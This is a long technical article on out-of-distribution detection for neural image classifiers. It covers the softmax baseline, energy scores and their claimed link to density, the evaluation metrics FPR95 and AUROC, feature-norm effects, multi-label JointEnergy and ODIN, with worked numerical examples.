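# Out-of-distribution detection with neural classifiers: energy scores, multi-class training and the one-class case

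## What an out-of-distribution detector decides and how it is judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs of a kind that its training did not cover. Inputs from the classes and distribution that the model learned from are in-distribution (ID). The need for OOD detection is clearest with classifiers. A network trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs has only two possible outputs, so it labels a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, and note that the network may give the wrong answer with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. Training on more pictures of cats and dogs would not fix this, since neither label is correct. A detector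 lets the system flag the photograph as unfamiliar and leave it to a person or a fallback procedure.

### From logits to a detector

Neural classifiers arrive at their output in two steps. All the layers except the last turn an input x into a vector of numbers, its features. The last layer computes one weighted sum of those features for each class, and the result for class k is that class's logit, fₖ(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

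pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The sum runs over the known classes, and the probabilities add up to one, so nothing remains for "none of these". A cat logit of 4 and a dog logit of 1 give 95% for cat and 5% for dog. Logits of 1 and −2 give exactly the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. (The energy score, which the next section derives, keeps the overall level that softmax discards.)

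Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, averaged over the training examples. With the logits above, the loss is 0.05 if the picture shows a cat and 3.05 if it shows a dog. Minimising the loss raises the correct logit relative to the others on the training examples. The loss does not depend on any other kind of input.

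A detector adds a score S(x) and a threshold λ to the classifier. It accepts x as familiar when S(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. Some scores use the logits, some the features, and some both. A post-hoc score doesn't require retraining the classifier. High scores mean familiar here, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of about forty methods, uses the opposite convention. The combined system has to classify familiar inputs correctly as well as flag unfamiliar ones, so a detector that ruined the classifier's accuracy would not be worth using.

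### New classes and changed appearances

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift from covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the labels are new and the look of the inputs changes with them, as when the cat-and-dog classifier is given an aeroplane. A badly blurred dog is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the set of labels stays the same.

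A detector should usually flag inputs with semantic shift and accept those with only covariate shift. The blurred dog still has a correct answer among the classifier's outputs. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting it: a human annotator would not label the picture as unknown, and a system that withholds its answer on flagged inputs would lose predictions it could have made correctly. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists exceptions, including medical image classification, privacy-sensitive uses and game-playing agents, where the designers may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training conditions. What counts as unfamiliar therefore depends on the application, and someone has to define it before testing starts.

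Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and supplied one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if some region holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the ID distribution's. The region consists of pairs of an input and its label, so a new class is automatically OOD because its label never occurs in the ID data. But the detector receives only the input, so it has very little information to identify a new class whose pictures closely resemble those of a known one, even though they are OOD by definition.

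### Three training situations

The data available for learning what is familiar vary widely. At best, they contain many classes and every example is labeled. The detector then computes its score from an ordinary classifier trained on these data.

In the second situation, the data still contain many classes but are unlabelled. A network can then learn features by self-supervised learning, which uses a task made from the data itself, such as predicting the angle of a rotated image. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) describes the usual next step, measuring how far a new input's features lie from those of the training inputs.

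In the third situation there is only one class, for instance pictures of one undamaged machine part. A softmax classifier fails here because softmax over one class is exp(f)/exp(f), which equals 1 for every input. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this a trivial solution, because the network meets its objective by assigning its only label to every input, normal or not. One-class learning therefore needs a different objective. The term can also apply to a dataset with many classes, since classical anomaly detection may ignore the available labels and treat the whole dataset as a single class, as Du, Sun and Li (2024) point out in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*

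Several neighbouring fields work on versions of the same problem, and their names overlap badly.

- **Open-set recognition** asks for correct classification of the known classes plus rejection of unknown ones, which is also what OOD detection with labels asks for. The difference is largely one of habit. Open-set researchers tend to split one dataset, training on six of the ten handwritten digits, say, and testing on the other four, while OOD researchers take the unfamiliar images from other datasets.
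- **Novelty detection** only has to separate known from new, with one training class or several. Salehi and colleagues reserve the term for the one-class version, as the extreme case of open-set recognition.
- **Anomaly detection** treats the normal data as a whole. It covers new classes but also changes of appearance, such as a defect in a manufactured part. For Salehi and colleagues its mark is that the training data may contain some unnoticed anomalies; the survey by Yang and colleagues records this only as a view held in part of the literature.
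- **Outlier detection** has no separate training stage and looks for the odd members of a given collection.

### Far, near and adjacent

Four image collections recur in the experiments. The image counts below come from *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark for classifiers that learn new classes over time, and from Zhang and colleagues.

- CIFAR-10: small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
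- CIFAR-100: the same numbers of pictures, spread over 100 classes.
- SVHN: street-view photographs of house numbers, with the ten digits as classes and 26,032 test images.
- ImageNet, here in its 1,000-class version ImageNet-1k: about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN is far OOD because digits differ from animals and vehicles in both meaning and simple visual statistics. CIFAR-100 is near OOD because it also contains pictures of objects, such as bottles and apples. Both CIFAR datasets come from the same parent collection, so a detector cannot rely on differences in how the images were collected. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping.

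Adjacent OOD is the newest of the terms. For this, Yang, Yu and Desell hold out some classes of a single dataset during training, then test the detector on them. For example, in a dataset of faces labelled by expression, the detector may have to flag a surprised face after training on the same person's happy and angry ones. These images are almost identical except for the expression.

On ImageNet, near OOD is harder than far OOD partly because of how the test sets were sorted. Similarity of meaning is hard to judge across a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into "near" and "far" by how well existing detectors performed on them.

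### Ten scores by hand

Suppose a detector gives ten test images the following scores, with higher meaning more familiar.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.90, 0.62 |
| Five OOD images | 0.95, 0.71, 0.66, 0.55, 0.40 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must drop to 0.62. Three of the five OOD images score above that (0.95, 0.71 and 0.66), so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%.

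AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The three top ID images each beat all five OOD images, which gives 15 wins. The ID image at 0.90 loses only to 0.95 and adds 4. The one at 0.62 beats only 0.55 and 0.40 and adds 2. That makes 21 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 84%, where guessing would give 50%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

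The area under the curve gives the same figure. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold falls. As the five OOD images are accepted, from highest score to lowest, the share of ID images already accepted is 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, which averages 0.84.

Raising the weakest ID score from 0.62 to 0.80 lowers FPR95 from 60% to 20% but raises AUROC only from 84% to 92%. This is because FPR95 depends on the ID inputs that look least familiar, while AUROC averages over all ID inputs. On a real test set of 10,000 ID images, 500 would fall below the threshold, so no single image could change FPR95 this much, but it would still be sensitive to the lower tail of the ID scores. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves them unchanged.

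Papers differ on whether they call ID or OOD images positive. Zhang and colleagues call OOD images positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. Under this convention, the detector in the original example flags every image scoring up to 0.95, including two ID images, so FPR95 is 40% instead of 60%. AUROC is 84% under either convention. Readers have to check which convention each paper uses before comparing FPR95 figures.

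Plain accuracy would be a bad substitute for either measure. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. The proportion of OOD inputs also matters when choosing a threshold, which a later section covers.

### The softmax baseline

The usual starting point is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. MSP is the softmax probability of the predicted class, and a low value suggests that the input is misclassified or out-of-distribution. It needs no extra training and ranges from 1/K to 1, where K is the number of classes.

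A classifier's predicted probability can be useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs even when it is a poor measure of confidence, because detection depends on how inputs rank against each other. In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits assigned an average probability of 91% to its predictions on random Gaussian noise. Real digits tended to score higher still, so the AUROC for telling them from the noise was 90%.

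Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes, and 85% for a digit classifier tested against typeface characters. They also held out topics from collections of news stories and newsgroup posts, a test that would now count as adjacent. AUROC on these ranged from 75% to 95% depending on the collection, so held-out classes are not always hard to detect.

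Zhang and colleagues later measured MSP under one protocol, averaging AUROC within each group of test sets:

| Training data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.0% | 85.2% |

In the middle row, the far sets were unexpectedly harder than the near sets. "Far" describes how different the images look to people, which may not match a score computed from logits. The figures also depend on ID test images resembling the training data. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known ImageNet classes to the ID side, the near-OOD figure for MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Most other detectors also lost more than ten points. In practice, detectors seem to flag many such images as OOD.

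MSP has held up better than one might expect, and Li and colleagues still counted it as highly competitive in 2025. This is partly because OOD detection remains hard for every score. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's validation set for mislabelled pictures that belong to none of the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labelled as an electric ray, and kept 655. These images passed the same collection process as the ID images, which removes most of the incidental cues that could tell the two apart. No combination of classifier and detector brought FPR95 below 51% on them.

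### Confidence far from the training data

Errors of this kind also occur on inputs that do not closely resemble the training data. In a very common type of network, confidence rises as inputs become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero.

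A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot re-enter a region it has left, and because there are finitely many of them, αx eventually stays in one region. There each logit has the form α·s + a, with its own slope s and constant a. The logit with the largest slope grows further above the others as α increases, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 1.

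Suppose the cat logit is 0.5α + 1 and the dog logit is 0.2α + 2. At α = 1 the classifier gives dog a probability of 67%. At α = 10 it gives cat 88%, and at α = 40 it gives cat 99.998%, although the input has not become more like a cat. Temperature scaling, a common way of softening softmax by dividing all logits by a constant, only delays this effect until α is larger.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two slopes are exactly equal, which is a mild condition. Its main limitation is that α must be free to grow, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much it matters. They scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN. They then projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and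 the CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them.

The problem is milder with ordinary photographs. The same CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on SVHN's house numbers, and using confidence as the score gave an FPR95 of 78% on SVHN. Hein and colleagues also proved that some classifiers do become uncertain far from their data. Radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to the training points, give every class a probability close to 1/K once an input is far enough from all of those points.

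## Computing an energy score from a trained classifier

The energy score is a post-hoc score that condenses all of a classifier's logits into one number and needs no other input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* as a replacement for MSP, and *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes it as widely adopted.

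### From the Gibbs distribution to a score

An energy-based model gives every pair of an input x and a label k a number E(x, k), its energy. Low energy means that the input and the label fit each other. The Gibbs distribution, borrowed from statistical physics, turns these energies into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(−E(x, k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−E(x, j)/T)

The temperature T is a positive constant, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. A softmax classifier whose logits are divided by T has almost the same formula:

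p(k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

The two agree if E(x, k) = −fₖ(x), so a large logit counts as a low energy. Physicists also define an energy for x as a whole, the Helmholtz free energy E(x), by writing the denominator as exp(−E(x)/T). Taking the logarithm of the denominator and multiplying by −T gives the energy score:

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T)

In practice the computation goes as follows.

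1. Run the input through the trained network and read off its K logits.
2. Divide them by T. At T = 1, the usual setting, this changes nothing.
3. Subtract the largest of these numbers from all of them, exponentiate the results and add them up. (Without the subtraction, a very large logit could overflow the computer's number format.)
4. Take the logarithm of the sum, add the largest number back, and multiply by −T. The result is E(x).
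5. Use −E(x) as the score, so that higher means more familiar, and compare it with a threshold chosen on ID data.

### What MSP leaves out

A three-class classifier might produce logits (10, 2, 1) for one input and (5, −3, −4) for another. Each logit is 5 lower for the second input. Softmax gives 99.95%, 0.03% and 0.01% for both, so their MSP scores are identical. Their energies at T = 1 are −10.0005 and −5.0005, which differ by exactly 5.

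The relation between the two scores follows from the definition of softmax. MSP is exp(f_max) divided by Σ exp(fₖ), where f_max is the largest logit. Taking logarithms at T = 1 gives

log MSP(x) = E(x) + f_max(x)

Liu and colleagues base their main argument against MSP on this identity. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a larger maximum logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

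Rearranging the identity gives −E(x) as the largest logit plus −log MSP(x). The second term is small when the classifier is confident, so the energy is then close to the negative of the largest logit. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows that negative energy always exceeds the largest logit, by at most T log K. At T = 1, this maximum is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

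The identity also implies that, for a given largest logit, the energy score rates an input as more familiar when its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is lower. Logits of (5, 5, 5) give a negative energy of 6.1, against 5.0 for (5, −3, −4), although the first input has equal probability for all three classes. One can defend this ranking, since an image may contain evidence for several known classes and still be familiar. But MSP ranks such inputs in the opposite order, and neither order is right in every case.

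Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of energy with two images given to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image had an MSP of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a house number from SVHN had an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. The energies are further apart, but MSP also puts the two images in the right order. Since FPR95 and AUROC depend only on order, the larger gap alone doesn't show that energy does better on these metrics. Comparing the two methods requires measuring how often the scores of ID and OOD images overlap across whole test sets.

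### The results from 2020

To measure that, Liu and colleagues trained WideResNets, a common type of image network, and tested each on six collections of OOD images. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces, and the four sets other than Textures and SVHN contain mostly scenes. Each cell below gives the MSP figure and then the energy figure, in percent.

| OOD test set | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
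|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 → 52.79 | 88.50 → 85.22 | 83.29 → 79.41 |
| SVHN | 48.49 → 35.59 | 91.89 → 90.96 | 84.59 → 85.82 |
| Places365 | 59.48 → 40.14 | 88.20 → 89.89 | 82.84 → 80.56 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 → 8.26 | 95.65 → 98.35 | 66.54 → 35.32 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 → 27.58 | 91.37 → 94.24 | 82.42 → 79.47 |
| iSUN | 56.03 → 33.68 | 89.83 → 92.62 | 82.80 → 81.04 |
| Average | 51.04 → 33.01 | 90.90 → 91.88 | 80.41 → 73.60 |

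On CIFAR-10, the improvement in FPR95 is large and appears on every test set, but AUROC rises by only one point on average, and energy does worse than MSP on Textures and SVHN. The two measures can disagree because FPR95 uses a single threshold, while AUROC covers all of them. Energy accepts fewer Textures images than MSP when both accept 95% of ID images, but it must do worse at some other thresholds for its AUROC to be lower. MSP could therefore have been the better choice for a detector run at a stricter threshold.

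With CIFAR-100 as the training data, three quarters of the improvement in average FPR95 comes from one test set, LSUN-Crop. On the other five, FPR95 falls by only about two points on average. For classifiers trained on SVHN, where the task is easier, average FPR95 falls from 22.52% to 13.83%.

Liu and colleagues also varied the temperature T from 1 to 1,000 and found that FPR95 on CIFAR-10 got worse as T increased, so they recommend T = 1. This may be because, for very large T, negative energy approaches T log K plus the average of the logits. T log K is the same for every input, so only the average logit affects how inputs rank, and the single large logit that marks a confident prediction has little effect on an average over many classes. As T approaches zero, negative energy approaches the largest logit.

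### Does energy measure density?

Besides reporting good test results, Liu and colleagues claimed that the energy score is "provably aligned with the density of inputs", where density means how concentrated the training distribution is around a given point. If this were true, a threshold on energy would flag exactly the inputs that the training distribution rarely produces. Later work adopted the claim. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats it almost word for word as a reason for using energy.

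The argument starts from a Gibbs distribution over inputs and labels together, as Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) set out in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. At T = 1 it defines

p(x, k) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(fₖ(x)) over all classes and all possible inputs. Adding up over the classes and taking the logarithm gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

Computing Z is infeasible for a realistic network, but Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by negative energy gives the same order as ranking them by p(x).

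All of this is correct, but p(x) here is only the density that the logits define. The claim also requires training to make p(x) resemble the density of the training data, and cross-entropy does not do that. Adding any function c(x) of the input to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of softmax by exp(c(x)), which cancels. The predicted probabilities and the loss on every training example stay the same, but the energy changes from E(x) to E(x) − c(x).

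Since the shift c(x) in the logits can be anything, the loss cannot determine the energy. Choosing c(x) = 2E(x) turns the energy into −E(x), which reverses the ranking. The classifier's predictions and loss stay exactly the same, but the average AUROC of 91.88% on CIFAR-10 becomes 8.12%. An ordinary network can produce a milder version of the shift. If h(x) is the feature vector, adding the same vector v to every class's weights adds v·h(x) to every logit.

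Energy can also be misleading for inputs far from the training data. In the earlier ReLU example, the cat logit was 0.5α + 1 and the dog logit 0.2α + 2 for an input scaled up by α. The energy there is −2.6 at α = 1, −6.1 at α = 10 and −21 at α = 40. Read as a density, this would mean that the input becomes vastly more common as it is scaled up. If α could grow without bound, Z would be infinite and the formula would not define a density. Energy therefore does not fix the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for softmax. In this example, the negative energy grows without limit, while MSP at least stays below 1.

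### JEM and the cost of a real density

Before the energy score was introduced, *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) pointed out the freedom to shift the logits and set out to use it. Its method, JEM (joint energy-based model), trains the network with ordinary cross-entropy and, at the same time, an objective that makes the training images likely under p(x). Unlike cross-entropy, this second objective fixes the energy.

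The second objective is hard to optimise because its gradient involves samples from the model's own distribution. JEM produces them by starting from random images and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to lower the energy, adding some noise at each step. Training then lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the generated ones. Samples tend to drift into regions that have no training data but too low an energy, and training then raises the energy there.

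Training took about 36 hours on one graphics processor, and the faster sampling method that Grathwohl and colleagues chose made it less stable. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.8% to 92.9%. Most of that loss seems to have come from removing batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations. Grathwohl and colleagues later trained such models with batch normalisation.

The AUROC figures below, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, suggest that density is not what makes energy work. If it were, one would expect a network trained in this way to be a better detector. Glow is a generative model that learns a density without being trained as a classifier. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The last row comes from Liu and colleagues, and the others come from Grathwohl and colleagues.

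| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log p(x) | 5% | 55% | 57% |
| JEM, log p(x) | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, MSP | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 91% | 87% | 78% |

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the energy paper, noticed that energy did much better in the paper than JEM's log p(x), even though log p(x) is negative energy minus a constant, which cannot affect detection. Since the formula is the same in both cases, it cannot explain the gap. The networks differ, and the one that was not trained as a density model has the more useful energy. This is hard to reconcile with the view that post-hoc energy works by estimating density.

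Even a good density estimate might not be enough to detect OOD inputs. Glow's 5% on SVHN means that it nearly always rates house numbers as more likely than the kind of images it was trained on. One possible reason, which Grathwohl and colleagues mention, is that in high dimensions a point can have a high density and still lie in a region so small that samples almost never fall there. In his thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) tested energy-based models trained as density estimators on both tabular data and images. On most datasets, they had no inherent advantage over other density estimators at detecting OOD inputs.

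### What a training step does to the energy

If density does not explain why familiar inputs get lower energy, something else about ordinary training must. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy pushes energy down on the training data. The shift argument concerns only which energies are compatible with a low loss, so they could still be right if gradient descent favours some of those energies over others.

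The effect of one step is easy to work out if the logits are treated as free numbers that training can adjust directly. For an example with correct class y, the loss at T = 1 is

L = −f_y + log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

A small gradient step of size η raises the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by ηpₖ. To first order, log Σ exp(fₖ) changes by the sum of these changes, each weighted by its class's probability pₖ. The weighted sum simplifies to

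change in log Σₖ exp(fₖ) ≈ η (p_y − Σₖ pₖ²)

Energy changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.815. If the first class is correct, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.815 = 0.085 and the energy falls slightly. If the second class is correct, the bracket is 0.05 − 0.815 = −0.765 and the energy rises nine times as fast as it fell in the first case. The energy never rises on a correctly classified example, because the sum of squares cannot exceed the largest probability. It rises on confident errors and can rise or fall on mild ones.

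Liu and colleagues are therefore right about a network that already classifies most of its training images correctly, which is the usual state of affairs late in training. Their conclusion does not hold for every example, though. It also has little to do with density, since the bracket contains only the predicted probabilities and the label. Images from crowded regions do take part in more steps, so an indirect link with density may exist, but an image that is easy to classify would get low energy in a sparse region as well. (With a single class, p_y and the sum of squares both equal 1, so the energy never moves. A later section returns to that case.)

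The changes to the logits in each step also add up to zero across the classes, so in a real network trained by plain gradient descent, cross-entropy never changes the average of the class weight vectors. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, gradually shrinks that average towards zero. The average logit should therefore stay small for every input, even though the loss alone does not determine it.

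The logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) in the softmax comparison have averages of 4.3 and −0.7, so a network whose average logits stay near zero would rarely produce such a pair. When the average is exactly zero, E(x) equals the average of log pₖ(x) over the classes, so the full set of softmax probabilities determines the energy. In such a network, MSP mainly discards the very small probabilities of the other classes, which can differ by orders of magnitude between two inputs whose top probability is close to 1.

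### Feature length and alignment

So far the logits have been free numbers, but a network has to produce them from its features, and with the same weights for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) writes the largest logit in a form that separates the relevant quantities. Applied to any class, it reads

fₖ(x) = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖h(x)‖ · cos(wₖ, h(x)) + bₖ

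Here wₖ is the weight vector of class k, bₖ is a constant for that class, and the double bars mean length. An input gets a large logit if its feature vector is long and points in nearly the same direction as the weight vector of some class.

Three classes in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and the classifier has no constant terms.

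| Feature vector | Logits | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 10, along class 1 | 10, −5, −5 | 99.9999% | 10.00 |
| Length 5, along class 1 | 5, −2.5, −2.5 | 99.9% | 5.00 |
| Length 10, halfway between classes 1 and 2 | 5, 5, −10 | 50% | 5.69 |

The energy score responds strongly to both shorter features and poorer alignment. MSP responds mostly to alignment, because the probabilities have already saturated in the first two rows. Energy should therefore work better when unfamiliar inputs produce short features that still point towards one class, while MSP may work better when they produce long features that point between classes.

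*CORE* (2026) also interprets energy as a measure of how strongly the features align with the classifier's weight directions overall. Any part of the features perpendicular to all of those directions has no effect on the logits, and therefore none on the energy. *CORE*, one of several newer methods that build on energy, adds a second score to capture that part.

Training favours long features for ID images. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) show in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that once an example is correctly classified, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss further. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the logits, even though this changes neither the predicted class nor the accuracy. It can do this by lengthening the features and turning them towards the weights of the correct class. An unfamiliar image that lacks the patterns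 the network has learned to respond to should have shorter features.

This growth also occurs for unfamiliar images. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, its logit vectors grew longer for SVHN images too. Detection therefore depends on ID images keeping longer logit vectors than OOD images. When Wei and colleagues removed the incentive for growth by rescaling the logits to a fixed length inside the loss, the average FPR95 of MSP fell from 49.52% to 15.65% on the same six OOD test sets that Liu and colleagues had used. Unchecked growth evidently makes softmax scores much worse at detecting OOD images.

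Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that hidden-layer feature vectors are often longer for ID inputs. They explain this by showing that a feature vector's length equals the largest logit of a classifier hidden in that layer, so length separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs as confidence does. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also treats features as usually shorter for unseen images. It warns, however, that unrecognisable images and adversarial ones, which are altered to mislead the network, can also activate a network's filters.

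Müller and Hein (2025), however, argue in *Mahalanobis++* that the pattern does not hold generally, and that the evidence for it came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. It does appear in some cases, such as blank or single-colour images, which often produce small activations and hence short feature vectors.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024), which fitted an explicit density to a classifier's features, gives some evidence that longer features are not more common. Longer features went with larger logits and higher predicted probabilities, as expected, but their length did not correlate with the estimated density when the density model used the raw features. A clear picture of a cat could therefore have unusually long features and count as improbable, while its energy score would mark it as highly familiar. The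 energy score is the better guide here for detecting new classes, but this is because it departs from the density.

### The same score on different networks

If the energy gap is a by-product of training, it should vary with how a network was trained. Müller and Hein's results on 44 ImageNet classifiers support this. Averaged over all models and five OOD test sets, FPR95 was 53.0% for energy and 52.7% for MSP, so energy no longer had the clear advantage it had in 2020. But the results varied by model. Energy beat MSP on 26 models and lost on 18, often by a wide margin.

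Energy had a lower FPR95 than MSP on 19 of the 20 models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet with roughly 21,000 classes, but on only seven of the other 24. On ConvNeXt-B, energy's FPR95 was 40.1% with this earlier training and 90.9% without it, while MSP's was 41.7% and 61.4%. On an ordinary ResNet50, energy's FPR95 was 95.9%, which is no better than guessing.

It isn't clear why the earlier training matters so much. Training on many more classes may give the network features that respond differently to new objects. The earlier training may also have included some of the classes that the test sets count as unfamiliar, which would inflate the result. Anyone who wants to replace MSP with energy should compare the two on their own network, since the logit formula alone isn't enough to predict which will work better.

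The last layer's weights and biases can also distort the score. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes have systematically larger logits on ID data, even when the evidence in the image is no stronger. Raw energy then partly reflects which class the network predicted, so *TriScore* subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

### Images with several labels

Softmax assumes that each input has exactly one correct class. A street photograph may contain a person, a dog and a bicycle, and a classifier for such images usually makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label. The probability that label k applies is

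pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / (1 + exp(fₖ(x)))

This is a softmax over two logits, fₖ(x) and a fixed 0, so the energy formula gives each label its own energy, −log(1 + exp(fₖ(x))). Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, add up the negatives of these energies to obtain a score they call JointEnergy:

JointEnergy(x) = Σₖ log(1 + exp(fₖ(x)))

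Suppose an image has a dog logit of 3, a cat logit of 3 and strongly negative logits for every other label. The dog and cat labels each add about 3.05 to the score, for a total of about 6.1. An image with only the dog scores about 3.05. The largest logit is 3 for both images, so it does not reflect the second animal.

Wang and colleagues interpret the score through a joint likelihood of the labels and, again, the density of the input, but it can be read more simply. Since log(1 + exp(fₖ)) equals −log(1 − pₖ), JointEnergy is minus the logarithm of the product of all the (1 − pₖ). If the labels are independent given the image, that product is the classifier's probability that none of them applies. A low JointEnergy then means that, according to the classifier, the image probably contains none of the known classes, which is close to what an OOD detector is meant to determine. The additive shift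 also no longer leaves the loss unchanged, because the second logit is fixed at 0 and adding c(x) to the others changes the predicted probabilities.

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on three multi-label image datasets and used images from ImageNet classes as OOD data. Using JointEnergy instead of the largest logit lowered FPR95 from 43.53% to 33.48% on MS-COCO, from 45.06% to 41.01% on PASCAL-VOC and from 56.46% to 48.98% on NUS-WIDE. MSP did far worse, with an FPR95 of 79.90% on MS-COCO.

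The gain depends on which per-label quantity one sums. Summing the raw logits gave an FPR95 of 95.46% on MS-COCO, presumably because the negative logits of the many absent labels outweigh the few positive ones, whereas JointEnergy's term for an absent label, log(1 + exp(fₖ)), is close to zero. Summing the probabilities worked much better. On PASCAL-VOC, its FPR95 of 38.57% was better than JointEnergy's, but its AUROC was worse, at 86.53% against 91.10%.

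## Choosing another score: logits, features or both

The energy score depends only on the logits, so two inputs with the same logits get the same energy even if their features differ. Other post-hoc scores use the logits differently, measure distances between features, or combine logits and features. Most of the standard scores date from 2017 to 2024, and they are now used mainly as baselines and as parts of newer methods.

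### Two older scores from the logits

The maximum logit score keeps only the largest logit:

S(x) = maxₖ fₖ(x)

The maximum logit needs no data beyond the ID examples used to set the threshold. It nearly equals negative energy when the prediction is confident, and the choice between the two rarely matters much. *CORE* compared seventeen scores on five combinations of network and training set, and the average AUROC was 81.0% for the maximum logit and 80.6% for energy.

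ODIN, from 2017, modifies MSP in four steps.

1. Divide the logits by a large temperature T, often 1,000, and take the largest softmax probability.
2. Compute the gradient of that probability's logarithm with respect to the pixels.
3. Change each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the probability.
4. Run the changed image through the network and use its largest softmax probability, at the same temperature, as the score.

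The third step is meant to raise the probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It costs a backward pass and a second forward pass, and someone has to choose ε. The temperature has a simpler effect. For large T, the largest softmax probability is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (f_max − f_avg)/T)

where f_avg is the average logit. If the average stays near zero, as it tends to after ordinary training, ODIN without the pixel changes ranks inputs almost exactly as the maximum logit does.

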